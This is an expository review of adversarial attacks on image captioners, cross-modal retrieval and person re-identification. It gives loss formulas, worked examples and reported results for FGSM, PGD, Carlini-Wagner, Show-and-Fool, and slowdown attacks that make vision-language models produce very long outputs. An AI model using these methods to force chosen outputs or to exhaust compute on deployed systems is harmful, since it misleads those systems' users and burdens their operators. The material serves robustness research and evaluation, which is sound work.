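# Adversarial attacks on image captioning, cross-modal retrieval and person re-identification

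## Adversarial perturbations and the three tasks

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that an attacker computes to make a trained model give a wrong output. In an image, it is usually a faint pattern spread over all the pixels, too weak for a person to notice. Researchers first found that these perturbations work on image classifiers, which pick one label from a fixed list, and developed the standard attack methods there. Others later adapted those methods to models whose output is not a label: captioners, which write a sentence about an image; retrieval systems, which search a collection for the images or texts closest to a query; and person re-identification (re-ID) systems, which look for a person seen by one camera in pictures from other cameras.

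In each case, the attacker defines a measure of how wrong the output is, then searches for a small change to the input that increases it. An attack on a classifier can use the training loss as this measure. There is no ready-made equivalent for a sentence, a ranking or the identity of a person not seen in training, so much of the research on these tasks consists of finding a substitute.

### Attacking a classifier

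Write $x$ for the image, $y$ for its correct label and $\theta$ for the model's weights. The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ is large when the model gives the correct label little probability. Training lowers the loss by changing $\theta$. The attacker leaves $\theta$ alone and changes $x$ instead, by adding a perturbation $\delta$:

$$\max_{\delta}\; L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\| \le \epsilon$$

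Here $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker allows. This is an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label. A targeted attack aims at one chosen label $t$ by minimising $L(\theta, x+\delta, t)$ under the same limit. Szegedy and colleagues, who first described the effect in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), fixed the target label and looked for the smallest perturbation that produced it, instead of setting a budget in advance.

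The size $\|\delta\|$ can be measured in several ways. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, $L_2$ is the Euclidean length of the whole change, and $L_0$ counts how many pixels differ. Carlini and Wagner (2016) use all three in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, but acknowledge that none is a perfect measure of what people see.

Szegedy and colleagues' search was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

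$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ holds one number per pixel value, and the sign of each number shows whether raising that value raises or lowers the loss. FGSM moves every value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. The targeted form, also described in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), uses the gradient for label $t$ and subtracts the step. Both forms need one backward pass through the network. In the best-known example, reprinted in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), a budget of 0.007 changed the predicted label from panda (57.7% confidence) to gibbon (99.3%). That budget is about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used a much larger budget of 0.25 on a scale from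 0 to 1. The digits remained readable, but a simple linear classifier got 99.9% of them wrong.

Their explanation is that many small changes add up to a large one. A linear unit multiplies each input by a weight and sums the results. If the attacker shifts each of $n$ inputs by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, and the weights have average size $m$, the sum moves by $\epsilon m n$. Suppose a colour image has 224 by 224 pixels, and so 150,528 values, and every weight has size 0.01. A budget of 0.007 then moves the sum by about 10.5. Random noise of the same strength mostly cancels out and moves it by about 0.03. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) treats the cause as an open question and cites work that disputes the linear explanation for large perturbations, but says that FGSM has still proved useful in practice.

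Taking only one step limits FGSM, though. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it produced error rates of about 63–69% for every budget from 2 to 32, according to *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018). The sixteenfold increase in budget made little difference, presumably because the gradient at the clean image poorly predicts how the loss changes far from that image.

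Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and computes a fresh gradient at each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the update as

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{k} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{k}, y)\big)\Big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, which pulls any value that has left the allowed range back to its edge. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 255, the budget is 8 and the step size 2. Some way into an attack, one step on three pixel values might look like this:

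| Pixel value | Original | Current | Gradient | After the step | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 127 | +0.030 | 129 | 128 |
| B | 60 | 55 | −0.002 | 53 | 53 |
| C | 250 | 254 | +0.110 | 256 | 255 |

Value A exceeds its budget, which caps it at 120 + 8. Value B has room left in its budget. Value C is within its budget but exceeds the brightest value an image can hold. B's gradient is tiny, but its step is as large as the others because the method uses only the gradient's sign. Multiplying each gradient by the change left after projection and adding the results gives the expected rise in the loss: 0.030 × 1 + 0.002 × 2 + 0.110 × 1 = 0.144.

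PGD could get stuck at a poor solution. To test this, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images from two small datasets. For each image, the runs ended at different points but with nearly the same loss, and there were no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They could not rule out isolated points with a far higher loss, but none of the restarts found one.

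The attack of Carlini and Wagner goes back to looking for the smallest perturbation. It works on the logits $Z$, the raw class scores before the model converts them to probabilities, and in its $L_2$ form it solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\, f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

If "panda" scores 8 and the target "gibbon" scores 5, then $f$ is 3, and it reaches 0 when the two scores are equal. With $\kappa$ set to 2, the attack continues until "gibbon" leads by 2. A binary search finds the smallest constant $c$ for which the attack succeeds. A change of variables, $x_i + \delta_i = \tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh w_i + 1)$, keeps every perturbed value between 0 and 1 without clipping.

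These attacks take far more computation than FGSM, which needs a single gradient step. When comparing loss functions, Carlini and Wagner ran 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 gradient steps in each. But their attacks succeeded on every image against defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. They tried seven candidates for $f$ and found a threefold difference in quality between the best and the worst. The worst was cross-entropy, the usual training loss. Its gradient is tiny near the clean image and grows steeply further out, so no single $c$ balances it against the size of the perturbation. The training loss need not be the best one to attack, even for a classifier, and this matters for the tasks below.

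### What the attacker can reach

All three algorithms need the gradient, which can't be computed without the model's weights. An attack with access to the weights is white-box, and one without it is black-box. Researchers differ on how to classify an attacker who sends queries to a model and studies its answers. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, count this as black-box, while Zhang and colleagues call it grey-box and keep "black-box" for an attacker who learns nothing from the target directly.

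The second kind of attacker computes the perturbation on a surrogate model that he can inspect and relies on it transferring to the target. Perturbations often transfer, but only partly. A digit classifier tested by Goodfellow and colleagues misclassified 89.4% of images perturbed for that kind of network, and 40.9% of images perturbed for a version they had trained to resist attack. Raising Carlini and Wagner's $\kappa$ can help, since an image that fools the surrogate by a wide margin can lose some of that margin on the target and still fool it. Researchers have not settled why perturbations transfer. Most of the explanations that Zhang and colleagues collect are that different models learn similar features or similar boundaries between classes.

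A universal perturbation is a single pattern that works on many images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) showed in *Universal adversarial perturbations* that such patterns exist for leading classifiers, are nearly invisible, and transfer well to other networks. An attacker can add the same pattern to new images without further computation.

### Three outputs that are not labels

A captioner has two parts. The encoder turns the image into vectors, and the decoder turns the vectors into words, one at a time. At each position the decoder gives every word in its vocabulary a probability, which depends on the image and on the words it has already produced. It adds the chosen word to the sentence and repeats the procedure until it produces a marker for the end. The probability of a whole caption for image $I$ is therefore a product:

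$$p(w_1, \dots, w_T \mid I) = \prod_{i=1}^{T} p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}, I)$$

Simple decoders choose the most likely word at each step. Others use beam search, which keeps several partial sentences and returns the one with the highest total score.

One could treat each possible caption as a class, but a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{40}$ strings of ten words. The product above still gives a loss for any one caption, so the bigger problem is that many captions are correct for the same image. Suppose the reference caption, written by a human annotator, is "a dog runs on the beach". An attacker who raises the loss of that sentence may get "a puppy is running along the shore", which is still correct. A targeted attack is difficult because it must produce the intended word at every position, and one wrong word changes the probabilities of all the words after it. The first attacks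 on captioning models therefore used a loss that covered all the words of a chosen sentence.

Retrieval systems search an existing collection, called the gallery, rather than generate new output. An encoder maps each item in the gallery to an embedding, a vector placed so that similar items lie close together. *Targeted Mismatch Adversarial Attack* (Tolias, Radenovic and Chum, 2019) describes the usual pipeline for images, in which a network extracts features, a pooling step condenses them into one vector, and the system scales that vector to length 1. To search, the system computes the inner product of the query's vector with every vector in the gallery and sorts the candidates by the result. For vectors of length 1, a larger inner product means a smaller distance. Image-text retrieval adds a second encoder for sentences and trains the two together so that a photograph and its description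 have nearby embeddings. An attack on such a system can be cross-modal, a term that *Adversarial Attacks in Multimodal Systems* (Kapoor, Pradhan and colleagues, 2025) uses for attacks that change one kind of input to affect how the model handles another.

This procedure uses no labels and has no fixed threshold at which an answer becomes wrong. Suppose the correct candidate lies at distance 0.30 from the query and a perturbation of that candidate moves it to 0.45. It loses first place if the nearest wrong candidate lies at 0.40, but keeps it if the nearest wrong candidate lies at 0.60. The same perturbation can therefore succeed in one gallery and fail in another, so an attacker who wants to change the ranking needs a loss that compares candidates with one another. The effect also depends on which image the attacker controls. Perturbing the query changes its distance to every candidate, while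 perturbing a candidate changes that candidate's distance to every query.

Re-ID is a retrieval task in which the query is a picture of a person from one camera and the gallery holds pictures of people from other cameras. Developers commonly train the encoder as a classifier over the people in the training set, often together with a triplet loss, which pulls two pictures of the same person together and pushes a picture of someone else away by a margin. After training, they discard the classifier, since its classes don't include the people in the test gallery, and the system compares only embeddings. An attacker could restore the classifier and raise its loss, but there is no correct label $y$ for a person who wasn't in the training set. Making the image look less like training person 212 does not necessarily move it away from other pictures of the person it shows. The attacker's loss therefore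 has to act on distances between embeddings, and it has to work for people whom neither the developer nor the attacker knew in advance.

### First steps beyond classification

Two papers from 2017 met the same problem in other tasks. Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017), in *Houdini*, looked at models whose official score has no usable gradient, such as the word error rate of a speech recogniser. Their loss multiplies that score by a smooth factor:

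$$\bar{\ell}_H = P_{\gamma \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)}\big[\,g(x,y) - g(x,\hat{y}) < \gamma\,\big] \cdot \ell(\hat{y}, y)$$

Here $g$ is the score the network gives an output, $\hat{y}$ is its prediction and $\ell$ is the error measure used in evaluation. The probability supplies the gradient, and $\ell$ weights it by how bad the mistake is. Against a network that locates a person's joints, Houdini reduced the share of correctly placed joints to zero in about 100 steps; an attack through the training loss had not done so after 300. In speech recognition, at the smallest perturbation budget tested, Houdini caused 2.3 times the word error rate of an attack through the training loss. Steering the transcript towards a chosen sentence was harder. When the target sounded very different from the original, the output was wrong but not necessarily close to the target, which suggests that forcing a network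 to produce a chosen caption may also be difficult.

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, kept the label loss but applied it to many targets in each image. Segmentation labels every pixel, and detection labels thousands of candidate boxes. Their method, dense adversary generation, assigns each pixel or box a wrong label, sums the differences between the correct and wrong scores, and at each step drops the targets that are already misclassified. One segmentation network's score on the standard measure of overlap with the true regions fell from 65.5% to 4.1%. When the same perturbations were randomly shuffled before being added, the score stayed at 65.5%, so the damage came from their arrangement rather than their size. The method works because segmentation and detection are classification repeated at many places in one image,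 whereas captions and rankings are harder to divide this way.

### Measuring the damage

The strictest measure for captions is exact match, the share of attacked images for which the model produces the attacker's target sentence word for word. The other common measures come from ordinary caption evaluation and compare the output with reference captions. For each $n$ from 1 to 4, BLEU computes the share $p_n$ of the caption's $n$-word sequences that also occur in a reference, counting each sequence at most as many times as it appears in that reference. It combines the four shares as $(p_1 p_2 p_3 p_4)^{1/4}$ and lowers the result if the caption is shorter than the reference.

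A fall in BLEU doesn't reliably show that an attack succeeded. If the only reference is "a dog runs on the beach", the caption "a cat runs on the beach" has matching shares of 5/6, 3/5, 2/4 and 1/3 for sequences of one to four words, and a BLEU of 0.54. The harmless paraphrase "a puppy is running along the shore" has no two-word sequence in common with the reference and scores 0. Using several references per image reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. CIDEr, a measure built for captions, also compares sequences of one to four words, but gives more weight to those that are rare across the dataset, so "dog" counts for more than "on the". It averages the similarity over all the references, and the usual version multiplies the result by 10, so scores above 1 are normal. CIDEr also gives no credit for a synonym that no reference contains.

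For retrieval, recall at K (R@K) is the share of queries with at least one correct item among the first K results. Re-ID papers report rank-1 accuracy, the share of queries whose first result shows the right person, which is R@1 under another name. Their protocols usually leave out gallery pictures of that person from the query's own camera, since those would be too easy. Mean average precision (mAP) looks at the whole ranking. For one query, go down the list, and at each correct item note what share of the results so far is correct; the average of those shares is the average precision, and mAP is its mean over all queries. (Detection has a score of the same name that averages over object classes.)

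Take a query with five candidates, of which A and B are correct, and let an attacker perturb the query.

| Rank | Before the attack | Distance | After the attack | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (correct) | 0.30 | C | 0.36 |
| 2 | C | 0.40 | D | 0.44 |
| 3 | B (correct) | 0.45 | A (correct) | 0.52 |
| 4 | D | 0.60 | E | 0.58 |
| 5 | E | 0.70 | B (correct) | 0.63 |

The attack lowers the average precision from (1/1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83 to (1/3 + 2/5)/2 = 0.37. For this query R@1 drops from 1 to 0, but R@3 stays at 1 because A is in third place. The attack looks like a complete success if only the top result counts, even though a user who reads the first three would still find the right item.

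Many papers instead report an attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs that meet the attacker's goal. This rate depends on which inputs they count. Suppose a system gets 80 of 100 queries right at rank 1 before an attack and 30 after it. Those 30 consist of 28 of the original 80 and 2 that it previously got wrong and now gets right by luck. R@1 falls by 50 points, from 80% to 30%. The attack success rate is 65% (52 of 80) if only the queries that were right before the attack are counted, and 70% if all 100 are counted and every wrong answer is a success.

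Guo and colleagues define the attack success rate over all adversarial examples. This is harmless if the test starts only from inputs the model handles correctly, which Tolias and colleagues describe as typical for classification. Otherwise, errors the model already made count as successful attacks. Carlini and Wagner point out that against a classifier with 80% accuracy, an attack free to pick the easiest wrong label needs no change for 20% of the images. Similarly, in the retrieval example, a perturbation of zero would have an attack success rate of 20% over all queries, but 0% over the queries that were correct before the attack.

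## Forcing a caption with access to the whole model

An attacker who has the weights of both the encoder and the decoder can calculate the probability of any sentence given any image, and the gradient of that probability with respect to the pixels. In *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) used this to make a captioner write a sentence of their choosing. They describe it as the first work on adversarial examples for image captioning. Their method, Show-and-Fool, attacks a captioner called Show-and-Tell, which has a convolutional encoder and a recurrent decoder. The decoder writes one word per step and passes a vector, its hidden state, to the next step. It receives the image only at the start, so any image information it uses later must be carried in the hidden state.

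### A loss for every word

Show-and-Fool has the same outer form as Carlini and Wagner's attack on classifiers:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \mathrm{loss}(I+\delta)$$

A larger $c$ gives more weight to success and less to keeping the perturbation faint. For each image, the attack starts with $c=1$, multiplies it by ten until it finds a perturbation that works, and then tries values in between. It uses the same change of variables as Carlini and Wagner's attack to keep pixel values in the permitted range, here −1 to 1.

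The new part is the loss. One choice is the negative log-probability of the target caption $w_1, \dots, w_T$, whose last item is the end marker:

$$\mathrm{loss}_{\log}(I+\delta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}, I+\delta)$$

The words in the condition come from the target caption, not from the decoder's own output. Suppose the photograph shows a dog and the target is "a cat sleeping". Early in the attack, the decoder would write "a dog" and continue from there. The attacker feeds it "a cat" instead and checks which word it would write next. This gives a useful gradient for the third word while the second is still wrong, so the attack can work on all positions at once.

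The log-probability can always improve a little, so this loss goes on rewarding words that have already won. Chen and colleagues' other loss uses the logits and stops at a fixed lead. Write $z_t(k)$ for the logit of word $k$ at position $t$:

$$\mathrm{loss}_{\mathrm{margin}}(I+\delta) = \sum_{t} \max\Big(\max_{k \ne w_t} z_t(k) - z_t(w_t),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

This is Carlini and Wagner's $f$, applied once per word. For "a cat sleeping" and $\kappa = 1$, leaving aside the end marker, the logits at some point in the attack might be these:

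| Words fed in | Target word | Its logit | Best rival | Its logit | Gap | Term in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | a | 9.0 | the | 6.5 | −2.5 | −1.0 |
| a | cat | 5.2 | dog | 8.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| a cat | sleeping | 6.1 | sitting | 6.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The loss is −1.0 + 2.8 + 0.4 = 2.2, and the lowest value it can reach is −3. "A" already leads by more than the margin, so only the other two words contribute to the gradient. Some steps later, "cat" might lead "dog" by 1.5 and "sleeping" might lead "sitting" by 0.5. The loss is then −1 − 1 − 0.5 = −2.5, and a decoder that always takes the most likely word writes the target. After it picks "a", the table's second row applies, so it picks "cat", and so on. Beam search might not write the target, because a sentence that starts with a less likely word can still have the higher total score.

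Chen and colleagues recommend the margin loss for testing captioners in general because the softmax, which turns logits into probabilities, can flatten the gradient. The derivative of a probability $p$ with respect to its own logit is $p(1-p)$, which is close to zero when $p$ is close to 0 or 1, and defensive distillation pushes probabilities to those extremes. But their first loss uses the logarithm of $p$, whose derivative with respect to the same logit is $1-p$. This is close to 1 for an unlikely word, so their argument gives little reason to expect a large difference between the two losses.

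### Keywords in any position

An attacker may only care that certain words appear. For keywords $K_1, \dots, K_M$, Show-and-Fool takes the same gap between each keyword and its best rival, but counts it only at the position where the keyword comes closest to winning:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{M} \min_{t}\; g_{t,j}\Big(\max\big(\max_{k \ne K_j} z_t(k) - z_t(K_j),\; -\kappa\big)\Big)$$

Without the gate function $g_{t,j}$, two keywords could compete for one position. Suppose "dog" has a logit of 7.0 at the second position, "cat" has 6.9, and every other word is far behind. The gap is −0.1 for "dog" and 0.1 for "cat", so the loss is already zero, yet the caption can have only one second word. The gate prevents this by replacing the value for $K_j$ at position $t$ with a very large constant if another keyword is the top word there. The minimum for "cat" must then come from another position, perhaps the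 sixth, where "cat" trails by 1.8, and the attack starts to raise its logit there.

The attack also has no target sentence to feed in as context, so it starts with the clean image's caption and replaces it every five steps with the captioner's current output. In one example, an attack using the keywords "dog", "cat" and "frisbee" changed the caption of a photograph of a cake to "A dog and a cat are playing with a frisbee".

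### Success on Show-and-Tell

The test used 1,000 validation images from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with human captions. For each image, the target was the caption that Show-and-Tell had generated for another, randomly chosen photograph. The keywords also came from such captions, excluding words like "a" and "the". A whole-caption attack succeeded only if the output matched the target exactly, and a keyword attack only if every keyword appeared in the output.

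| Goal | Success, margin loss | Mean $L_2$ size | Success, log-probability loss | Mean $L_2$ size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole caption | 95.8% | 2.21 | 95.4% | 1.86 |
| One keyword | 97.1% | 1.59 | 99.2% | 1.31 |
| Two keywords | 97.5% | 2.36 | 96.9% | 2.02 |
| Three keywords | 96.0% | 2.63 | 95.7% | 2.12 |

The two losses had nearly the same success rate, but the log-probability loss produced smaller perturbations. The perturbations are faint with both losses. On an image of 299 by 299 pixels, the usual input size for this encoder, an $L_2$ size of 2.21 corresponds to a typical change in pixel value of about half a step on the 0 to 255 scale. A thousand gradient steps took about 38 seconds per image on one graphics card.

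Many of the failed attacks came close. At the highest setting of $c$, captions that missed at least one of the three target keywords still contained about 1.6 of them on average. When the attack failed to force an entire caption, the result still shared much of its wording with the target.

### Fixing some words and leaving others free

Show-and-Fool can force a whole sentence, or a set of words that may appear anywhere in the caption. In *Exact Adversarial Attack to Image Captioning via Structured Output Learning*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019) studied the case in between, where the attacker fixes the words at certain positions and the model fills in the rest, as in "a ___ riding a ___". The probability of such a partial caption is the sum of the probabilities of every sentence that fits it. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a caption with two gaps has 100 million such sentences.

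Xu and colleagues' first solution is expectation maximisation, which alternates between two steps. It first estimates how likely each word is to fill each gap, with the perturbation fixed. It then fixes those estimates and changes the perturbation to raise the expected log-probability of the sentence. It keeps only the three most likely words for each gap, so with two gaps it sums over nine sentences.

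Their second solution is a structural support vector machine, a method that learns by comparing complete outputs. It fills each gap with the most likely word, then searches for the highest-scoring competing sentence, adding a bonus to a sentence's score for each fixed word it gets wrong. It then updates the perturbation to raise the target's log-probability relative to that of the competing sentence. Show-and-Fool's margin loss also compares the target with alternatives, but it does so one word at a time, always following the target's earlier words. The structural method instead compares whole sentences, so each word of the competing sentence follows the words already chosen for that sentence.

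The experiments covered 1,000 COCO images with five targets each. Besides Show-and-Tell, Xu and colleagues attacked two captioners, Show-Attend-and-Tell and SCST, whose decoders receive image features at every step. Show-Attend-and-Tell also weights image regions differently for each word, and SCST's developers trained it with reinforcement learning. Each cell below gives the success rate of expectation maximisation, followed by that of the structural method.

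| Captioner (encoder) | Every word fixed | Three words free |
|---|---|---|
| Show-Attend-and-Tell (ResNet-101) | 99.26% / 98.06% | 56.04% / 75.26% |
| SCST (ResNet-101) | 99.20% / 98.04% | 51.78% / 75.98% |
| Show-and-Tell (Inception-v3) | 44.04% / 49.24% | 34.08% / 39.78% |
| Show-and-Tell (ResNet-101) | 34.28% / 36.58% | 19.62% / 19.14% |

The attack succeeds less often when the attacker fixes only some of the caption's words and leaves the others free. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the uncertainty each free word adds, which affects the fixed words after it. But the drop comes from a weakness in the search and doesn't show that the captioner is robust. Xu and colleagues made the partial targets by deleting words from full captions, and their attack forced those full captions more than 99% of the time on Show-Attend-and-Tell. An attacker who wants "a ___ riding a ___" could therefore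 write a sensible sentence that fits the pattern and force the whole sentence.

The gap between the captioners is harder to dismiss. Xu and colleagues attribute it to how the image reaches the decoder. If the image arrives at every step, the gradient for each word goes directly back to the pixels. In Show-and-Tell, the gradient for the seventh word must first pass back through all the earlier steps, and success did fall at later positions in the sentence. The gap remained when Show-and-Tell had the same kind of encoder as the other two captioners. The table's last row repeats that result from the supplement to Xu and colleagues' paper.

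Even so, 44.04% can't be the highest success rate possible on Show-and-Tell, since Show-and-Fool reached 95.8% on the same design. The gap is most likely due to the weight given to the size of the perturbation. Show-and-Fool searches for a suitable weight for each image, whereas Xu and colleagues used one weight for all of them. When they varied the weight on Show-Attend-and-Tell, the success rate of expectation maximisation ranged from 99.56% with the weakest penalty to 1.18% with the strongest.

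Xu and colleagues also reran Show-and-Fool with a fixed weight, on the copy of Show-and-Tell that Chen and colleagues had used. The margin loss forced 65.86% of captions, expectation maximisation 71.34% and the structural method 49.96%. Expectation maximisation had forced only 44.04% on Xu and colleagues' own copy, so they concluded that the checkpoint (the particular set of trained weights) affects the result. They may be right, but they had also changed the software and made the penalty on size ten times heavier. The heavier penalty should have lowered the success rate, so it doesn't explain the rise, though the software might.

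Their objection to Show-and-Fool's derivation is better founded. In one step, Chen and colleagues treat the softmax normaliser, the sum over all words that turns logits into probabilities, as a constant, which leaves only the target words' logits to maximise. But the normaliser changes with the image. Suppose a perturbation raises the logit of the target word, "cat", from 5 to 8 and that of "dog" from 8 to 12. If these are the only two serious candidates, the probability of "cat" drops from 4.7% to 1.8% even though its logit has risen. The margin loss avoids this problem because it subtracts the highest competing logit from the target's. In the rerun, maximising the bare logits succeeded for 52.26% of captions, nearly 14 percentage points fewer than the margin loss.

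Xu and colleagues also criticize the margin loss for judging each word separately instead of the sentence as a whole. Their results don't support this criticism, since the margin loss beat their structural method in the rerun. However, they caution that the settings differ too much to say which method is better.

### How well the perturbations transfer

Chen and colleagues took perturbed images that had forced the exact target on Show-and-Tell and gave them to Show-Attend-and-Tell. Both captioners used an Inception-v3 encoder and had learned from COCO, though their weights differed. Two captioners often describe even a clean photograph differently, so an exact match would have been too strict a test. They instead measured how similar the new caption was to the target and to the caption of the clean image. In BLEU, the results for two settings were:

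| Setting | Mean $L_2$ size | Similarity to the target | Similarity to the clean caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\kappa = 1$, $c = 10$ | 3.3 | 0.109 | 0.203 |
| $\kappa = 10$, $c = 1000$ | 21.8 | 0.245 | 0.066 |

The second captioner's output was still closer to its original caption than to the target with the faint perturbation, but closer to the target with the strong one. The two captioners' descriptions of the same clean image had a similarity of 0.352, so a similarity of 0.245 is about 70% of what one could reasonably hope for. Chen and colleagues call their perturbations "highly transferable" on this basis, but the ones that transferred successfully were about ten times as large as the average in the main experiment.

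Captions rarely transfer word for word. In the supplement to Xu and colleagues' paper, a second captioner reproduced at most 2.34% of full captions exactly across twelve combinations of captioners and methods, and most combinations stayed at or below 0.2%. On the same scale, their perturbations were less than half as large as Chen and colleagues' strongest ones, which may explain part of the difference between the two papers' results, but the exact-match measure probably explains more. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the target was "A man riding a wave on top of a surfboard", and Show-Attend-and-Tell wrote "A man on a surfboard in the air". That might satisfy an attacker, but it counts as a failure under exact match.

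### Is a captioner harder to attack than a classifier?

Chen and colleagues claim that attacking a captioner is "strictly harder" than attacking a classifier because, if every caption is a label, the attacker has to hit one label among an almost infinite number. But the number of possible captions doesn't by itself show that the attack is harder. The loss divides a caption into about ten choices, each among thousands of words, and supplies a gradient for every choice. Each is similar to the single choice an attacker faces with a classifier that has thousands of labels.

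They also took 800 images from ImageNet and used two attacks on classifiers, Carlini and Wagner's and an iterative form of FGSM, to make Inception-v3 output a chosen wrong label. Both attacks succeeded on every image. They then gave the perturbed images to Show-and-Tell and checked whether the caption contained a word from the target label or from any of the broader categories up to five levels above it. For "broccoli", for instance, "vegetable" or "food" counted. Even by this generous standard, Carlini and Wagner's attack changed the caption as intended for only 22.4% of images, and iterative FGSM for 34.5%.

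The experiment shows that attacks on labels transfer poorly to captions. To change a label, a perturbation only has to alter the encoder's features in ways that affect the classifier's final layer, and a decoder may use the same features differently. Comparing the difficulty of the two tasks would require attacking each model with a loss designed for it. Chen and colleagues' figures come close to this comparison, with success rates of 100% for labels and 95.8% for exact captions. The perturbations were of similar size, 2.87 for Carlini and Wagner's attack and 2.21 for Show-and-Fool, though the attack on labels aimed for a wider margin. The captioner may therefore have been slightly harder to attack.

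The choice of targets made the task easier, too. Each target was a caption that Show-and-Tell had already written for another photograph. Chen and colleagues chose them this way on purpose, so that a failure wouldn't simply mean that the captioner was unable to form the sentence. But it means that at least one image exists that produces exactly the target, and Show-and-Tell's decoder knows an image only through one vector. A perturbation that brings this vector close enough to the other photograph's will succeed, however many other sentences there are. (Attacks that use only the encoder rely on this.)

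Xu and colleagues also tried target captions with unfamiliar sentence structures. Only one of their three captioners, Show-Attend-and-Tell, produced a passive sentence, and none produced a relative clause. The test was small and informal, but it suggests that it is easier for a faint perturbation to select among the sentences a captioner already tends to write than to make it write new kinds. The claim that captioning is harder may well be true for such targets, which Chen and colleagues excluded.

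Xu and colleagues also tried untargeted attacks, which lowered the probability of the original caption without aiming at another, and the captioner produced ungrammatical strings of words. They explain that a classifier always switches from one valid label to another, while a meaningful caption has countless meaningless ones around it. They therefore consider it pointless to count how many captions an untargeted attack changes. They are right, since a changed caption may be nonsense, a false description or a paraphrase, but researchers can still measure how much worse the captions become. They also conclude that captioners have not learned grammar very well, but they illustrate this with only two images, both of which they had altered to make the original caption unlikely.

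### Making the caption longer

An attacker can also aim at the cost of a caption instead of its content. The decoder runs once for every word and stops only when it produces the end marker or reaches a set maximum, so delaying the end marker makes the captioner slower. Chen, Song and colleagues (2022), in *NICGSlowDown*, lower the logit of the end marker at every position. With $l_i^{k}$ for the logit of word $k$ at position $i$ and $p_i$ for the decoder's probabilities there, their loss is

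$$L_{\mathrm{end}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(l_i^{\mathrm{end}} - \mathbb{E}_{k \sim p_i}\, l_i^{k}\Big)$$

The second term is the average of the logits, weighted by probability. It replaces the softmax normaliser, so the gradient is the same as that of the end marker's log-probability.

Lowering this loss alone is slow. While the caption still reads "a dog runs on the beach", the end marker remains the likely next token. A second loss of the same form therefore lowers the logits of the words the captioner currently chooses. Once these words change, the caption is no longer likely to end in the same place.

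Chen, Song and colleagues tested four captioners with recurrent decoders, two on COCO and two on the smaller Flickr8k. Their attack increased the number of decoder runs by 409–484% with an $L_2$ limit on the perturbation and by 115–380% with an $L_\infty$ limit. Attacks designed to make the output wrong, including PGD, increased it by at most 87%. GPU time rose less, by 55–297%, presumably because the encoder still runs only once. BLEU fell by 69% or more, so the longer captions were also poor.

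The highest figures probably reflect the maximum caption length of 60 tokens (here, words). On one captioner, length increased by exactly 483.86% under three different settings of a tuning weight, as would happen if clean captions averaged just over ten tokens and every attacked caption reached the limit. A lower limit would reduce the damage, but Chen, Song and colleagues argue that a suitable one is hard to choose because the right length varies so much. Their examples of human captions range from 2 to 37 words. They used white-box access throughout and did not test transfer.

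Gao, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Inducing High Energy-Latency of Large Vision-Language Models with Verbose Images*, extended the idea to vision-language models that write with large transformer decoders. These models often sample each word from the likelier candidates, so the caption for an image can vary between runs and there is no fixed sequence of chosen words to suppress. Gao and colleagues still lower the probability of the end marker at every position, but replace the loss on chosen words with two others. One evens out the probabilities at each position, so that many words become possible. The other makes the decoder's internal vectors for successive words more varied by raising their nuclear norm, a smooth substitute for the number of independent directions among them.

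With an $L_\infty$ budget of 8 on the scale from 0 to 255 and a limit of 512 tokens, the average lengths on 1,000 COCO images were:

| Model | Clean image | NICGSlowDown | Verbose image | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 10.0 | 179.4 | 318.7 | 32-fold |
| BLIP-2 | 8.8 | 103.5 | 226.7 | 26-fold |
| InstructBLIP | 63.8 | 93.7 | 140.4 | 2.2-fold |
| MiniGPT-4 | 45.3 | 232.8 | 321.4 | 7.1-fold |

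Gao and colleagues summarise this as a 7.87-fold increase, which is the ratio of the average lengths across the four models. The increase varied widely between models, and InstructBLIP's output barely doubled in length. Gao and colleagues conjecture that design, training and size account for the differences. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect.

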